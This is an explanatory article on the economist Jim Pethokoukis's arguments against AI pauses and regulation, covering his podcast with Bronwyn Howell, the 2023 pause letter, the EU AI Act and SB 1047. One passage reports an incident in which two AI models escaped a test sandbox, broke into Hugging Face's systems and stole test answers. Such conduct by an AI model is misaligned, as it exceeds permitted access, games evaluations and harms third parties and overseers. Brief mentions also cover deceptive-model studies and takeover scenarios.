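# Jim Pethokoukis and his podcast Political Economy on AI regulation, pause proposals and safety legislation

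## Who is Jim Pethokoukis, and where does he set out his views on AI rules?

James (Jim) Pethokoukis is an American journalist and policy analyst who writes about economic growth and technology from the free-market right. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, where he holds the DeWitt Wallace Chair, edits the blog AEIdeas and hosts the podcast Political Economy, according to Foresight Institute's biography, *James Pethokoukis*. Before joining AEI, he was Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews, the commentary arm of Thomson Reuters, and business editor and economics columnist at US News & World Report, according to Breakthrough Institute's *James Pethokoukis*.

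His book, *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised*, came out on 3 October 2023. *Building the Future the Past Promised*, a review in The Daily Economy, describes him as wanting to bring back the future imagined in Star Trek, The Jetsons and Walt Disney's EPCOT. He also writes a Substack newsletter, Faster, Please!, with essays going back to at least April 2021. He presents AI as a source of growth in nearly all of this work, and his views on AI rules follow from what he thinks happened to growth in the past.

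### The slowdown after 1970

He summarized that history in May 2024 for Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist at The New York Times, in *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast* (2024), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. American productivity grew fast in the decades after the Second World War, and experts in the 1960s expected that to continue. Growth slowed in the early 1970s and has stayed slow except for a period around the late 1990s. Pethokoukis's rough estimate was that if the old pace had held, an economy of about $25 trillion might be two or three times that size, and a median family making $80,000 a year might be making $150,000.

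Pethokoukis blames the slowdown only partly on bad policy. The great inventions of the industrial age, such as the combustion engine and the electrified factory, had already delivered most of their gains, and new ideas had become harder and more expensive to find. But the United States also chose to spend less on research than it had in the 1960s and to start regulating, in his words, "as if regulation would have no impact on innovation". Part of his starting point was a paper by the Yale economist Ray Fair, who noticed that around 1970 infrastructure spending fell as a share of the economy while the federal budget went into deficit. Fair wondered whether Americans had become less interested in the future.

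Pethokoukis thinks interest in research faded once NASA had won the race to the Moon. On regulation, he points to the environmental laws of the period, above all the National Environmental Policy Act. He told Klein that hardly anyone who voted for it imagined it would one day make it hard to build a wind turbine factory. He also mentioned President Nixon's idea of a thousand nuclear reactors, which the new rules made impossible, and a dam in Tennessee that stalled over a tiny endangered fish, the snail darter.

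Klein was then writing a book about why America builds so little, and he had reached some of the same conclusions from the left. He was sure that the laws of the 1970s, taken together, make it hard to build, and he agreed that the United States had made nuclear power much too difficult. He was less sure that this explains the slowdown. Many of those laws worked, and the smog in Los Angeles is far thinner than it was in his childhood. If American mistakes were the cause, some other rich country should have avoided them and raced ahead, but none did. France built far more nuclear power and still does not have electricity too cheap to meter.

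Pethokoukis answered that other countries made different mistakes, and that some causes of the slowdown were common to all of them. The second point is a large concession, because if shared causes slowed every rich economy at once, American regulation can explain only part of the American slowdown. Stories about reactors and dams can't be used to measure how large that part is. The thesis is plausible as a partial account, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how a given rule will affect AI.

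The thesis is also less anti-government than one might expect from AEI, since half of the remedy is more public money for research. He told Klein that he would like to try scaling up DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds long-shot technology, and he called the government's crash programme for Covid vaccines a proof of concept.

Pethokoukis calls people who share this outlook Up Wing. In his 2022 Faster, Please! essay *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing*, he used the term for anyone on the left or right who favours faster technological progress and economic growth and accepts the upheaval they bring, and he gave Klein as an example. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, coined the term in the 1970s, but Pethokoukis traces his own version to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who later predicted a future of abundance. He describes Down Wingers as people who accept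 stagnation as a fact of life and expect any further growth to enrich billionaires and damage the planet.

He has since applied the label to the AI debate. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (August 2026), Pethokoukis called the activists behind the opposition to data centres "Down Wing through and through" and suggested that AI might bring the last fight between the two camps. But the label sorts people by temperament, and it doesn't fit some critics of AI. James Miller, a Smith College economist who appeared on the newsletter's podcast, Faster, Please!, in 2025, is a committed believer in markets and thinks most technologies have turned out fairly well, yet he expects AI to destroy humanity.

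AI matters so much to Pethokoukis because it could end the slowdown. A week before his book appeared, Pethokoukis (2023), in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*, discussed a paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on whether AI could push world growth above 30 percent a year. In ordinary growth models, the supply of workers is more or less fixed. If AI systems can do people's work, investment can buy more workers, whose output pays for still more AI workers. The researchers estimated that growth would pass 30 percent once an AI system that replaces one person costs less than $15,000 a year, provided that the economy invests at least a fifth of its output. They thought explosive growth this century "about as likely as not". Pethokoukis responded, "I'll take it!" The list of things that might prevent it included regulation and misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims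 their makers never intended. He thought most of these obstacles, taken one at a time, looked surmountable.

Three years later, Pethokoukis openly acknowledges that the growth is still a forecast. A Federal Reserve paper found that AI had so far played little or no part in the recent rise in US productivity growth. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis (2026) was not surprised by this finding, and he expects AI to contribute to productivity growth in the future.

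### The podcasts, the newsletter and what counts as his view

Political Economy is an interview show in which Pethokoukis talks to one guest, usually for 20 to 35 minutes. AEI has put lightly edited transcripts of episodes on its website. Apple's directory lists 201 episodes of AEI's *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* and shows it as active from 2012 to 2025. AEI's own count is higher, since its page for the episode *Hal Brands* (2025) is numbered 330.

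Judging by episode titles, very little of *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* concerns AI. A listing of the show covers a hundred entries from April 2021 to November 2025, and four of them name AI in the title. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed how to think about AI in March 2022, Brent Orrell discussed AI and workers in April 2023, Bronwyn Howell discussed AI regulation in May 2024, and Hal Brands, a foreign-policy scholar at AEI, discussed allies, autocrats and AI on 11 November 2025. Howell's is the only episode with AI regulation as its stated subject. AI may well have come up in other episodes, such as those on microchips or science funding.

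The show also seems to have stopped. It was close to weekly in 2021 but had only 12 episodes in 2025, and the Brands interview was still the newest in the listing in April 2026. AEI's short list of Pethokoukis's latest work, beside his *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (2026) at the end of November, includes episode 113 of Faster, Please! — The Podcast but no Political Economy episode.

That second podcast belongs to the newsletter, and much of his discussion of AI has moved there. Its guests have included Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Tom Davidson, who studies what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who advocates lighter rules, appeared in Faster, Please!'s *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*. AEI now also posts episodes of the newsletter's podcast on its own site, so finding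 a remark there doesn't establish which of the two shows it comes from.

His fullest statements on AI rules are therefore scattered over the AEI podcast, the newsletter and the newsletter's podcast, with shorter signed posts on AEIdeas. An essay under his name gives his own view, but a question to a guest may not, because part of an interviewer's job is to put the other side. In the Howell episode, for instance, he said other people had argued to him that early guardrails would prevent a disaster, spare the industry a political backlash and so produce more innovation in the long run. Quoted without that attribution, the argument would make him look like a supporter of regulation. Elsewhere in the same conversation he said he worried about a strict, restrictive approach becoming the default. That remark is better evidence of his view because he was speaking for himself, though he made it only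 in passing.

His colleagues' views also can't be taken as his own. In September 2026 his think tank, AEI, published *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, a commentary open to slowing the most advanced AI if China shows matching restraint. The same month, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption.

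### Precaution and permission

The Howell episode is still the best place to find the terms Pethokoukis uses in his argument. Howell teaches at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, studies the regulation of new technologies and is a nonresident senior fellow at AEI. Pethokoukis opened *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024) by asking for a definition of the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back or restrict a new technology until someone has shown its harms to be absent or acceptably small. Howell pointed out that the principle allows release within guardrails. Setting guardrails assumes that the people who set them know which harms they are guarding against.

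The people at risk from a new medicine are those who take it, and the science and testing behind it give a reasonable idea, before it goes on sale, of which doses are safe, marginal or unsafe. Howell claims that regulators have no comparable knowledge of AI's risks. Models turn out to have capabilities that nobody planned, so nobody can list in advance all the harms to check for. A regulator facing that uncertainty may block something useful or set up defences against a danger that never existed.

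The comparison with medicine helps Howell's case less than it first appears to. Drug companies also do not know all the side effects of a new compound at the outset, and they run trials to find them. The example could therefore be a reason to test AI models more rigorously before release. Howell's point about control is stronger. A drug maker has contracts with the firms that handle its product and can shape the conditions of its use, while the developer of an open-source model cannot know what others will do with it, because anyone may download and alter it.

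Pethokoukis thought the definition described quite accurately how governments had approached AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It fairly describes the debate in 2024, but it was premature as a description of the law, as Howell also said, because the EU's AI Act was not yet in force and most of the American provisions were standards still to be written.

The opposite approach is permissionless innovation, in which developers release products without asking anyone first and society deals with the harms as they appear. Pethokoukis summed it up for Howell as "Let a thousand flowers bloom." His favourite precedent is the internet of the 1990s. In a passage quoted by the John Locke Foundation, written after the 2024 election, he urged the incoming Trump administration not to strangle AI and cited Bill Clinton's hands-off treatment of the internet as the model. When he asked Howell whether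 that light touch had been a historical quirk, Howell's answer did not fully support his case. Howell said that the internet, unlike AI, grew up inside a national security project, and that people may have trusted it more because they assumed the military had made it safe.

Ex ante regulation requires a developer to meet certain rules before building or releasing a product, such as getting a licence or passing a compulsory test. Ex post remedies apply after a harm has happened. Pethokoukis listed for Howell existing laws that provide such remedies, including those on product recalls, consumer protection, and the common law on negligence and defective design. He asked why everyone talked as though no laws applied to AI, and Howell agreed that these laws cover it.

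Ex ante regulation and the precautionary principle are different, though easily confused. A law that makes a company publish its safety tests before release is ex ante regulation, but the company may go ahead whatever the tests show. To be fully precautionary, the law would have to make the company wait for an official's approval.

That difference became a political issue in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Vice President Vance with its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the White House was considering formal oversight. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, responded "Yikes" to the idea of approving frontier models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. His alternative is less well documented because the rest of the essay is only for paying subscribers. An anonymous digest of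 the newsletter, Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, summarises it as public disclosure of the labs' safety practices, with independent checks. This account is second-hand, but it fits the essay's title.

His position is roughly that AI could end fifty years of disappointing growth, so he sees harm in every delay. He thinks developers should not need the government's permission to build or release a frontier model. Existing law and remedies after the fact should deal with most harms, and the labs should be open about their safety work. He opposed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also thinks American rules should take account of Chinese competition, as he argues in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (Pethokoukis, 2026). His position assumes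 that any damage AI does will be visible soon enough, and small enough, to be repaired afterwards.

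## Why did he oppose the 2023 call to pause AI, and what does he say about a slowdown now?

Pethokoukis replied to the pause letter within days of its March 2023 release, and most of what he has said since about slowing AI draws on that reply. By 2026, some heads of the leading labs were themselves asking for a slowdown. He still doesn't want one, but he has started to think it might happen.

### What the signatories wanted

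More than a thousand people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

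The proposal was narrower than many of its critics assumed. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing systems, and the signatories wrote that they did not want to pause AI development in general. Labs and outside experts would use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

But those protocols had to meet a very demanding standard, making systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories thought nobody should build powerful AI before being confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. This comes close to the precautionary principle. The letter also gave no method for verifying a halt. It listed tracking large pools of computing power among the things governments and developers still had to set up.

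### Vaccines, the bomb and lost productivity

Pethokoukis (2023) opened *No to the AI Pause* by asking what the previous three years would have been like if someone had paused research in the late 2010s on mRNA, the technology behind the main Covid vaccines. He also asked whether a pause on atomic weapons research in the 1930s might have kept the war in the Pacific going into 1946. He recalled that Albert Einstein instead urged President Roosevelt in August 1939 to start an American programme, warning that Nazi Germany might be working on a bomb.

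Both examples are technologies already known to have delivered what their backers wanted. A fair test would also include technologies that did serious harm and measure how often a pause would have helped. The mRNA vaccines reached the public only after trials on tens of thousands of volunteers and authorisation by the Food and Drug Administration, the kind of permission Pethokoukis rejects for frontier models. In his defence, the letter would have stopped labs from building new models at all, whereas drug law does not stop a company from developing a vaccine.

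The atomic example comes from a world war, when American leaders had reason to fear that the enemy was ahead. In March 2023 the leading AI labs were American and there was no such emergency. The bomb also created a danger that governments have had to manage ever since, so people who want to slow AI can also cite it.

He turned next to growth. Two days before the letter appeared, he had written that generative AI might end the half-century slowdown in productivity, and now people were calling for a halt. Other opponents of the letter gave more detail on the harm a delay might do. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), Brent Orrell of AEI, Adam Thierer of R Street and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution described a visit to the Cleveland Clinic, where they learned how AI helps doctors detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early. They warned that a pause might delay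 or forfeit such advances.

But they described the letter as a call to freeze AI deployment and research, which it wasn't. A hospital could have kept using and improving its diagnostic software, and businesses could have spent the six months learning to use GPT-4. The actual loss would have been a six-month delay in whatever the next generation of models added.

Pethokoukis's recent posts give some reason to think this loss would have been small, at least in the short run. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reported a survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the general public in which about 80 percent of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. At the end of November, he wrote that businesses will eventually learn to use AI efficiently but that "patience is still required". If companies are slow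 to adopt the models they already have, a short gap before the next model does less damage, though it still does some because the slow adoption of that model also starts later.

### The race with China

"I won't apologize for making geopolitics central to my pro-progress case," Pethokoukis wrote in the same essay. He quoted former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Schmidt had argued in Foreign Affairs that "whichever country develops the technology first will have a massive advantage". That country, he said, could use AGI to develop better AGI and so pull ahead in every other field of science and technology. Schmidt compared the result to America's brief nuclear superiority in the late 1940s.

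A six-month delay matters less in such a race if the finish is far off, and in 2023 Schmidt thought AGI was still years and perhaps decades away. The nuclear comparison isn't especially reassuring either, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Schmidt's argument also works only if the leading country keeps control of AI systems that are designing their own successors, and many supporters of a slowdown doubt that it would.

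The China argument is most effective against a pause that binds only American labs, but the signatories had asked for one that included everybody. Pethokoukis partly acknowledged this when he said he had problems with the idea whether or not it was workable across countries. In the same issue of the newsletter, he interviewed Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, who said more bluntly that China would stop "under no scenario".

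Orrell, Thierer and Meserole supported the same worry by citing the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty. That treaty had no inspection system, so the example is an argument for verification, which the letter's signatories also wanted. However, the critics were right about the practical problems. Nobody in March 2023 knew how to verify a worldwide halt in training, and the halt could not have begun immediately, which is what the letter asked for.

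In the May 2024 episode of the newsletter's podcast, Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis put what he called an "amateurish thought experiment" to Thierer. He asked how Washington would have reacted if a Chinese company such as Tencent or Alibaba had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and claimed to be two or three years ahead. He thought the shock would have been "bigger than Sputnik", the Soviet satellite of 1957. He thought Americans would have been asking who was to blame for a massive defeat instead of discussing lost jobs or The Terminator, and that nobody would have dared to suggest missile strikes on America's own data centres.

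Thierer liked the line and had already used it in testimony to a House committee. He thought fear of falling behind was a big part of why Congress had become less keen on strict AI rules since 2023, along with some exhaustion with talk of existential risk. He also reminded Pethokoukis that China was not the only competitor. Two months after Meta released what was then the largest open-source model, the United Arab Emirates released one that was two and a half times as large.

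The thought experiment is convincing as a guess about politics, since Americans probably would have worried about different things if the company had been Chinese. But that doesn't establish which worries are justified. ChatGPT would have had the same flaws and the same effects on jobs if Tencent had built it, and the panic he imagines might have led to good or bad policy.

The argument also depends on facts about China that the people making it often don't know. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, described the reasoning he keeps hearing, which is that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He had heard many clever people in the industry admit that they were not China experts and then defend a strategy that depends on what China will do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026)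 describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the race story may be wrong about China's aims, and it has made international cooperation harder.

None of this proves that China would agree to slow down, but it does mean that "China won't stop" is a prediction somebody has to test, ideally by asking China. In his May 2025 essay *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, Pethokoukis argued that America should already be in talks with China about the day after AGI. That is a different subject from slowing down before AGI arrives, but both would require some of the same trust and communication channels between the two countries.

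### Would a temporary pause have ended?

In 2023, Pethokoukis objected most strongly to the precautionary principle he saw in the call for a pause, an objection that did not depend on China. He feared the principle would "one day push for a permanent pause", leaving humanity well short of AGI and without a powerful tool for human flourishing. He said he was no AI technologist, and he took the signatories' case at face value instead of treating it as a ploy by companies that had fallen behind. This was generous, since Musk had registered his own AI company earlier that month.

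He closed with Captain Kirk of Star Trek telling his officers that "risk is our business". It is a good speech, but Kirk's crew had signed up for the voyage, while most people who would bear the risks of advanced AI have had no say.

Pethokoukis feared that a pause would become permanent, but he didn't explain why people who agreed to stop for six months would fail to start again. One possible reason is that the letter set a minimum of six months but no maximum, and a lab that had to show its next system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt might never manage it. Officials would also have little reason to end a moratorium if, as Castro said in his interview, policymakers fear headlines about accidents and will keep hesitating until they are equally afraid of headlines about benefits that came too late.

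A reader who commented under the essay compared the proposal to the pause on American student loan repayments, which the government had repeatedly extended. Repayments did resume that autumn, after three and a half years. A closer precedent for AI is biologists' 1974 moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA. They met at Asilomar in California the next February, agreed on safety rules and went back to work. In 2026 the Trump administration suspended access to two Anthropic models for several weeks, then restored it.

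Pauses can end, then, but whether they do seems to depend on who decides. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to resume their experiments, just as AI companies would want to resume training models. Officials in charge of a legal moratorium would have less to gain from lifting it. Pethokoukis's fear is therefore more plausible for the government moratorium, which was the letter's fallback, than for the voluntary six-month halt that the signatories asked for first.

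Castro also questioned whether anyone needed to stop, because he thought work on AI's risks could and should proceed alongside AI development. The signatories agreed that it should but said it wasn't happening. They argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control, and that a pause would let the safety work catch up. People who favour an early pause add that governments and labs can't stop at the last safe moment, because arranging a halt takes time and nobody will know when that moment has come.

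The labs did carry on with development and safety work in parallel, and an incident in July 2026 gives some idea of the result. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Castro could say that ordinary security worked, since Hugging Face contained the intrusion. But it did so days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, which reflects poorly on parallel safety work.

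### AI 2040 and the employees' letter

By then Pethokoukis had come to take self-improving AI fairly seriously. In May, in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he accepted that there was real evidence for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster, but he thought the bottlenecks were real too.

He was much less patient with AI 2040, a new scenario in the series that began with AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had published the first scenario the year before. AI 2027 describes a race between the United States and China towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and has two endings. In one, a superintelligence with its own aims kills everybody with a bioweapon. In the other, a committee of American company and government figures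 controls the superintelligence and life becomes wonderful, though the committee might be able to rule as dictators.

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) applied a rule about courtroom testimony to the sequel, AI 2040. If a witness lies about one material fact, a jury may disregard the rest of the testimony. He proposed that readers may likewise treat a whole scenario as absurd if one key premise is plainly absurd. He found the economic argument of AI 2040 weak even for someone who accepts its technological argument, so he doubted the policy recommendations that the scenario helps to support.

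The legal rule fits badly here, because a lie is evidence about a witness's honesty, while a mistaken premise in a forecast affects only the conclusions that depend on it. If the forecast is wrong about how fast AI will change the economy, its economic recommendations are weaker, but the worry about losing control of AI could still be sound, because a system can be dangerous without first creating wealth. He is right, though, that a detailed story can make its assumptions feel more solid than they are.

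Two weeks later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that ever becomes necessary. As Nolan explained, they did not ask anyone to slow down now. They said the world lacks those tools, so the verification problem of 2023 was still unsolved.

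They turned to Washington because no lab wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each lab might prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains by going faster whatever the others do, so they all go faster.

Pethokoukis responded the next day with an essay titled "Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown". In his own summary of it, Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, repeated that he favours continued progress and gave five reasons for his deep scepticism that government will do much to delay AI:

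- his experience of following attempts to regulate social media
- the transformative benefits that AI could bring
- political polarisation
- the Trump administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort
- competition with China

He also did not expect profit-seeking companies to act without government in the lead. But he acknowledged that warnings from chief executives, the backlash against data centres, the OpenAI break-in and more collective letters might together produce an intentional slowdown.

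This is mostly a forecast about politics rather than a change of heart. Polarisation and a weak administration could prevent a slowdown even if it were a good idea. Only the benefits of AI and the competition with China are also reasons to oppose one. His low opinion of the administration's abilities is only half right. It may be unable to run a careful international programme, but it can evidently hold up a model quickly. By late July it had suspended the two Anthropic models and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another, although, as Nolan noted, it did so with few rules and little transparency.

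The expected date of AGI had kept moving later on Metaculus and Kalshi, two sites where people predict future events, despite a lot of news about rapid progress. He suggested that forecasters may have expected "paced development" all along. That's possible, but they might also have decided that the remaining problems are harder than they look. If he is right, the dates should move later whenever a coordinated slowdown becomes more likely, and anyone could check whether they did when the employees' statement came out.

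The statement's supporters have an answer to Pethokoukis's earlier fear that a pause would become permanent. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who signed the statement, said that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, 2026). But Pethokoukis was worried about what other people would later do with the mechanisms for a pause, and Ball's good intentions can't resolve that concern.

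### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei went further on 12 September, calling for a global slowdown in an essay published days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he described the speed of progress as a warning sign. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he outlined a law for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

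Pethokoukis does not appear to have replied to Amodei by name in September or November. Three days after the first essay, he published *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*, and the following week he wrote that calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence "were inevitable". Those calls partly bear out his 2023 prediction that precaution would one day lead people to demand a permanent stop. But no temporary pause had become permanent, and Amodei was not asking for a ban. Pethokoukis would probably still dislike the November plan, because if the government can block training, developers need its permission.

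Pethokoukis and Amodei are closer on China than one might expect. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critique of the September essay, noted that Amodei also thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Bauschard thought Amodei had asserted this danger more than he had demonstrated it. Pethokoukis's use of Schmidt's argument also leaves open which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination.

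His AEI colleagues did address the slowdown directly, and they disagreed with each other. The September commentary from AEI was open to a slowdown if China matched it. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, told AI leaders to look for solutions within their own companies rather than pass the problem to politicians. Pethokoukis would like her advice to the extent that it avoids new regulation, but it relies on the labs to restrain themselves while their competitors speed ahead, and he had written in July that he didn't expect the labs to do that.

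## What do he and his guests object to in the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and US proposals?

The fullest case against AI legislation on AEI's Political Economy is in the episode *Regulating AI*, from 17 May 2024. Pethokoukis and his guest, Bronwyn Howell, agreed about nearly everything but emphasized different problems. He talked mostly about the people who write the rules and how little they know. Howell talked more about who would pay for the rules, and she made most of the specific complaints about the EU.

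### What lawmakers know

Pethokoukis thought the early proposals for guardrails came from speculation instead of testing. In his conversation with Howell, he called them "a lot of guesstimates" by people at AI companies. He didn't see why running such a company should qualify anyone to predict the harms of a system that doesn't exist yet. Howell thought engineers might even be biased the wrong way, because they know their own system so well that they lose sight of how the public will use it.

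This was a fair description of much of the debate in 2024, but developers sometimes know things about their models that nobody else does. For example, Pethokoukis's AEI colleague Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, credited Anthropic's in-house tests with revealing how dangerous its Mythos model could be. Someone who doesn't know what harms AI will cause also has no basis for saying they will be small.

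Pethokoukis also asked whether Congress might pass an American AI Act and congratulate itself without having solved anything. Howell agreed that it might, and said the activity relieved pressure on politicians to do something. She added that most companies already test their models because releasing a harmful product isn't in their interest. But trusting companies to police themselves can also give a false sense of security, particularly if most of the damage from an accident would fall on people who aren't their customers.

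His answer was existing liability and consumer law, which does give companies a reason to be careful. Such laws work best when a victim can identify who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay, so they protect less well against a very large disaster.

Pethokoukis seemed to object most strongly to lawmakers' lack of humility. He listed earlier rules on nuclear power, housing and data privacy that in his view had slowed progress in ways their drafters didn't foresee, and he complained that lawmakers were sure this time would be different. He admitted that this might not even be a question, which makes it good evidence of his own view.

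Howell answered with the example of an old rule that required a man carrying a flag to walk in front of every car. Lawmakers were worried about runaway horses, she said, although an engine is easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch the man instead of the car, so they weren't ready for fast traffic when the rule ended. The rule is a good example of regulation designed for the previous technology. But driving licences and compulsory brakes are also ex ante regulation, and hardly anyone wants to abolish them.

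### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help the police, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties.

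Separate rules apply to general-purpose models like GPT-4. Developers must document these models, and if training one took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations, they must normally also test it for large-scale risks and reduce those risks.

Howell was mistaken when he told Pethokoukis that the European Parliament had not yet approved the Act. Parliament had approved it on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46. National governments gave their final approval on 21 May, four days after AEI published the episode, and the Act entered into force that August. Howell was right on the point that mattered for their discussion, which was that no company had to obey the law yet.

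The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. One reason was that the technical standards for how to comply weren't ready. Pethokoukis had asked Howell how regulators could hope to keep up with a technology that would look different in two years. The delay suggests he had a point, and so does the European Commission's first draft, from 2021, which had no rules for general-purpose models.

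Howell's main complaint was that the Act defines risk by the part of society it is meant to protect rather than by what the software does. If the aim is to protect certain people, she suggested, lawmakers could restrict who may use AI instead of who may produce it. Her complaint describes the high-risk tier quite well, though the rules for general-purpose models are based on the model itself. The high-risk tier's approach isn't obviously a flaw, because the same model can write a birthday poem or reject a job application, and a biased answer does much more harm in the second case.

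She also argued that the EU's reporting requirements are so expensive that only rich companies will be able to take part. She wondered whether this was deliberate, since limiting advanced models to rich companies would mean somebody could always pay for the damage, creating a kind of insurance fund.

Pethokoukis had reached a similar conclusion through Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University whose article "Generative AI is Doomed" he mentioned to Howell. In *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, Pethokoukis explained that Goldman expects compliance costs to leave the industry with a few large companies, whose power will prompt regulators to intervene again, raising costs and removing more competitors. Goldman also pointed out that AI companies have no equivalent of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Pethokoukis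 found this persuasive and thought the best hope might be for AI to progress much faster than regulation.

The loop is plausible, but regulation is only one cause of concentration. Even without regulation, training a frontier model costs far more than a start-up can usually raise. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of size or spending can help small competitors, because they don't have to comply.

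Howell thinks much innovation comes from students and hobbyists working in basements, and that rules written to satisfy the most fearful people will shut out these open-source developers. Pethokoukis agreed, noting that Google's founders were Stanford students, not IBM employees. But the EU AI Act exempts free, open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, and no hobbyist trains a model that large. The danger to these developers is more indirect, because they depend on models that big companies give away, and those companies may stop if the law holds them responsible for what strangers do with the models.

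### California's SB 1047

That worry about strangers became one of the main issues in the fight over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the bill was meant to protect the public from AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime. It would also have set up a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

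SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and some expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a cyberattack. California's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

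Pethokoukis does not appear to have published a signed piece about SB 1047. The closest thing on his own shows is a remark by Adam Thierer on the newsletter's podcast, Faster, Please!, in May 2024. Colorado's governor had just signed what Thierer called the first major AI regulation in that state, and Thierer warned of "a bigger and badder bill pending right now in California". He probably meant SB 1047, but he didn't name it or say what was wrong with it.

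John Bailey, a colleague of Pethokoukis at AEI, explained his objections to SB 1047 in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (Bailey 2024), after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected most to making developers liable for what other people do with their models, which he compared to penalising carmakers for accidents. He also thought the bill ignored the harm caused by delay, which he said could include lives lost to slower drug discovery. Bailey still wanted more safety research and transparency, and he did not regard the veto as a free pass for the industry. He cited studies in which models had behaved deceptively.

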